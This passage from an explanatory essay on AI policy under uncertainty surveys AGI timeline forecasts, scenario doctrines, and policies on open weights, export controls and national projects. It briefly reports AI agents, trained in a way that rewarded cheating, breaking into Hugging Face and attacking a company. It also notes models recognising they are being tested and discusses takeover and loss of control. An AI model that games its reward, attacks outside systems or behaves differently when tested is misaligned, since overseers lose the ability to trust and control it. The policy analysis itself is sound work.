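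They also argue, without relying on numbers, that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant. But people exposed to a risky AI project haven't agreed to the risk, so doing nothing can also be hard to justify to them.

### How far forecasts of AGI diverge

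Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) collects forecasts that differ by about two decades. The table shows some of them, with the achievement each forecaster predicted.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
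| Dwarkesh Patel | Learn any white-collar job as easily as a human | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Fully automate remote work | Median 2045 |

Differences in definition explain some of this spread. Full automation might require companies to adopt AI as well as laboratories to build it, which would push Erdil's date back. Wording can matter a great deal even within one survey. In 2023, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

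But differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement. Also in 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians ranged from about four years away to about forty. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier, but a large gap remains.

Each forecaster is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will reach his threshold by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks people often appear to disagree because one emphasises the chance of AGI within a few years and another emphasises the more likely longer wait, although his own forecast supports both claims.

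Ord told Wiblin that he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he considers it less likely. He compares a minister who plans only for a preferred date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes it won't. His point is a good one, but the mayor can't decide what to do from a broad forecast alone, because the decision also depends on what an evacuation costs and how quickly people can leave.

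If the licensing law in the example lasts five years, someone who accepts Ord's forecast would choose A. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, which is above the threshold of one in nine. A sceptic who put the chance at one in twenty would choose B, so their disagreement about the forecast would affect which policy they supported.

### When the date matters less than it seems

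Miles Brundage, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that most useful actions don't depend on when AGI arrives. He wrote that governments and companies need better risk assessment, competent staff and serious regulation whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away, though he accepted that the best choices would differ if it were one year away or a hundred. He added that he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare much, because they still had to study the actual systems and persuade people who had ignored the forecasts.

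Comments on Brundage's post give counterexamples to his claim. If a safety measure costs billions and helps only if AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that arrival doubles the measure's expected benefit. A researcher might improve existing safety methods if the deadline were 5 years away, look for better concepts if it were 10, and train successors if it were 20. Brundage concedes that whether to fund computing power for a preferred laboratory could depend more on when AGI arrives than the decisions in his own examples do. His claim therefore holds for cheap, broadly useful measures, but less well for expensive or slow ones.

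People can also react too strongly to a forecast. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against abandoning projects that would peak in 2029 for faster but worse ones, because a project can do good before AGI is expected to arrive, and AGI may come later than expected.

Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time reduces its expected value by roughly 20%. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have much effect should still choose it about half the time. The main reason to act sooner is that fewer people work on AI governance now than probably will later, so each person can make more difference.

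Ord's views on timing also suggest which work to do early. Detailed work on a distant danger is often misdirected because nobody yet knows what form the danger will take. Work that grows or remains useful in many situations is safer to start early. This includes training people, building institutions and checking that the overall effort is heading in the right direction. A government could train AI inspectors now and write the detailed tests when it knows more about the systems. Work that has to go through many stages in order is an exception, and may need to start before anyone understands the danger well.

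In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor propose multiplying the probability of a scenario by its leverage, meaning how much good someone's effort would do if that scenario came about. They consider scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They think efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if this automation happens within 2 to 10 years, while efforts to improve a future without a takeover have the most if it happens later.

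A researcher might expect to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and 1 point in the 2035 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that avoiding a takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. If the researcher assumes 40% and gives 2027 a 20% probability and 2035 a 50% probability, work aimed at 2035 is worth more than twice as much as work aimed at 2027. But MacAskill and Taylor present their estimates as rough. They rate the 2035 future above the 2045 one partly because they expect China to have more influence later, and someone who disagreed would get different numbers.

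### Four views of the scenarios

Step 1 of the procedure, listing the scenarios, is already controversial. Amadori and colleagues sort experts' expectations into three doctrines:

- On the dominance doctrine, whoever first develops superintelligence keeps control of it and gains overwhelming power over everyone else.
- On the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, which probably leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
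- On the replacement doctrine, AI takes over some or most human work but doesn't give one actor the power to defeat all others.

The dominance and extinction doctrines rest on similar assumptions about the speed of progress but differ on whether developers can control powerful systems. Better evidence of control should therefore shift someone from the extinction doctrine toward the dominance doctrine, while evidence of slow progress should make both less likely. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge across the doctrines, so a policymaker could reasonably give some weight to each.

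Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They think the main dangers come from people and companies using AI for their own ends, so they recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks first and to quickly shut down and redesign any system that behaves badly.

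OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports only part of this. Its staff had early warnings, but testing continued until the agents broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that agents trained with reinforcement learning to pursue a single long-term goal would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But the July agents, whose training had rewarded cheating, were effective enough to attack a real company. OpenAI tightened its controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but only after the harm had occurred.

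Barnett and Scher hold the extinction doctrine in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The paper describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rates the main risks of each.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
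| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to control AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: states slow one another's projects by threatening to interfere | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

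These ratings are judgments, and the low risks in the top row depend on states halting AI and keeping it halted. A government can only decide to attempt a halt, so it should also weigh how likely the attempt is to fail and how much harm failure would do. If rivals agreed to a halt and one cheated, the others could be worse off than under a modest agreement they could verify.

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a wider range of dangers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could speed up research enough to bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Governments would then face hard and often irreversible decisions in quick succession about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse think society should prepare for some of these decisions now because it can't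 leave all of them to later AI systems. Their argument is a reason to work on institutions even if developers solve the problem of control. But it depends heavily on the speed of research, which the need for laboratory experiments or factories could reduce.

### What the camps say to each other

The main sceptics and alarmists have discussed their disagreement directly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three *AI 2027* authors, who expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Both sides agree that training alone can't make AI safe, because alignment remains unsolved. According to a summary of the article, they also want developers to be transparent, independent auditors to check them, and governments to be able to track AI progress. They would prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or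 improving itself unmonitored.

The two sides agree on these measures but still disagree about the future. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied separately to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can control it without aligning it, and that policymakers can set speculative risks aside. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*.

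A compromise between two camps can produce a bad policy. If one side wants open models for everyone and the other wants tight security for a few, publishing half of the strongest models would give attackers access and still leave many defenders without the best tools. The procedure works better here because it lets the camps agree on one policy and openly disagree on another.

### Policies that help in most scenarios

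Incident reporting is an example of a robust policy. If AI progress slows, reports still help companies fix faulty products. If AGI is close, they might give a government enough warning to switch policies in time. The burden is mostly staff time and some embarrassment, so the policy can be worthwhile even if AGI isn't highly probable.

Government officials who can test models would also be useful in both cases, for judging an ordinary medical product and for noticing when AI begins to automate its own research. Their tests could give false reassurance if a model recognises that it is being tested, as explained earlier. A government should therefore fund this testing capacity but not treat a clean result as proof of safety.

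Protecting model weights against theft also helps in most scenarios, but Barnett and Scher describe one, Threat of Sabotage, in which too much security could be destabilising. In that scenario, security has to keep out terrorists but be weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt one another's projects. A government that relies on this kind of deterrence therefore has to decide whom its security should keep out, while one that rejects it can treat stronger security as helpful across scenarios.

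Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies include incident reporting, more technical expertise in government, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and help for defenders. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say governments have done little of this, and they blame a slow American federal government in which many people can block action. A president can issue an order more easily than get Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals to cooperate on a programme. This difficulty weakens their case for resilience policies somewhat, because such policies achieve little if nobody carries them out.

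An Off Switch falls between the robust and the contested policies. Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the ability to halt it, because that ability would also help against terrorism and instability. An Off Switch would also make a timely switch more likely in the earlier example. But it might require governments to monitor chips and research closely, and they could use the same powers to protect favoured companies or suppress critics. The case for emergency plans and voluntary exercises is therefore much broader than the case for a permanent system of control.

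Robust policies may also be too weak on their own. A government that chooses only measures everyone accepts will sometimes avoid the most important decision. For example, reporting, testing and security could all work well and still leave a developer free to build a system that nobody can control.

### Open weights and export controls

The case for open-weight release depends mainly on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that open models increase competition, let more researchers study safety and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. If thousands of organisations rely on the same closed model, one flaw could expose them all, as when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that keeping a model closed may delay attackers by only a few months.

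Barnett and Scher reply that open release would greatly increase the danger from terrorists, because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect the later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Testing how well these safeguards stop skilled people with AI assistance would therefore be more informative than another general AGI forecast. Because wide access may help defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology, each field needs its own tests.

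As in the flaw-finding example, a few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it, but not if a similar open model is already available. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should want stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before offering the model through a service it can switch off.

The case for export controls depends on how soon AGI arrives relative to how long the controls remain effective. They may slow China at first, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord warns that the controls may have backfired by 2035, when China will have had 13 years to improve that industry. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter AGI timelines.

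Suppose the controls introduced in 2022 set China back by 20 months, but its growing chip industry makes up 2 months of that each year. The benefit to the United States then disappears in late 2032. Kokotajlo's forecast gives about a 63% chance of AGI by January 2033, so the controls would probably still help when AGI arrived. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of 2038, they would more likely have become a disadvantage by then.

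The calculation assumes that a larger American lead is good. Others dispute this because a larger lead could frighten China or give Washington too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip controls a fairly modest measure but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, since people can still use open models and rent access to closed ones. The evidence to watch is the output and quality of Chinese chips, how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and whether the American lead produces any extra safety work.

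### Secrecy and a national AGI project

Secrecy is useful if outsiders would mainly copy what they learned, and harmful if they would mainly use it to check the developer. A method that made AGI ten times cheaper to train could help criminals or a hostile state, which is a strong reason not to publish it. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if only a few companies know how the best systems work, only their staff can study those systems closely. Secrecy would also help a developer hide an accident or an attempt to seize power.

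A government can often require disclosures that help inspectors without helping thieves. For example, it could require a company to protect its weights and training methods while disclosing incidents, test results and how it uses its best models internally. This is harder when the same fact would help both, such as why a new training method works. A few trusted inspectors could review such facts privately, but rivals might not trust inspectors from the developer's own country.

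The case for a national AGI project depends most on whether the project could control what it built. Supporters can argue that a single project would apply safeguards consistently, end the race between domestic companies and limit the spread of dangerous models. If AI is a normal technology, however, the project would mainly reduce competition and slow useful products. If AGI is close but uncontrollable, reaching it first would not be an advantage.

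Barnett and Scher list seven challenges for such a project. It would have to stay ahead, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have only a 48% chance of meeting all seven. The true chances probably aren't independent, and the project might still achieve some of its goals after a partial failure, but the list shows that being good at building AI wouldn't be enough.

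Whether a country should build AGI depends just as much on the alternative. Suppose a controlled AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it, a loss of control is worth −100 to everyone, and a verified agreement not to build AGI is worth 0. A national project is then better than the agreement only if the chance of keeping control is above about 91%. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, with the same chance of control, and its success is worth −20 to the country, the national project is better than letting the rival build it at any chance of control above zero. So the country needs to know whether the rival is really racing and whether it would accept a verifiable agreement.

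Starting the project could change the answer, since an undecided rival might respond with its own. An international project might avoid some of this pressure, but it would still need a way to stop members from using shared research in secret national projects. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists his 2026 series on what an international project should look like. A government that is unsure about control or about its rival could first invest in testing, security and talks, and decide in advance what evidence would justify going further.
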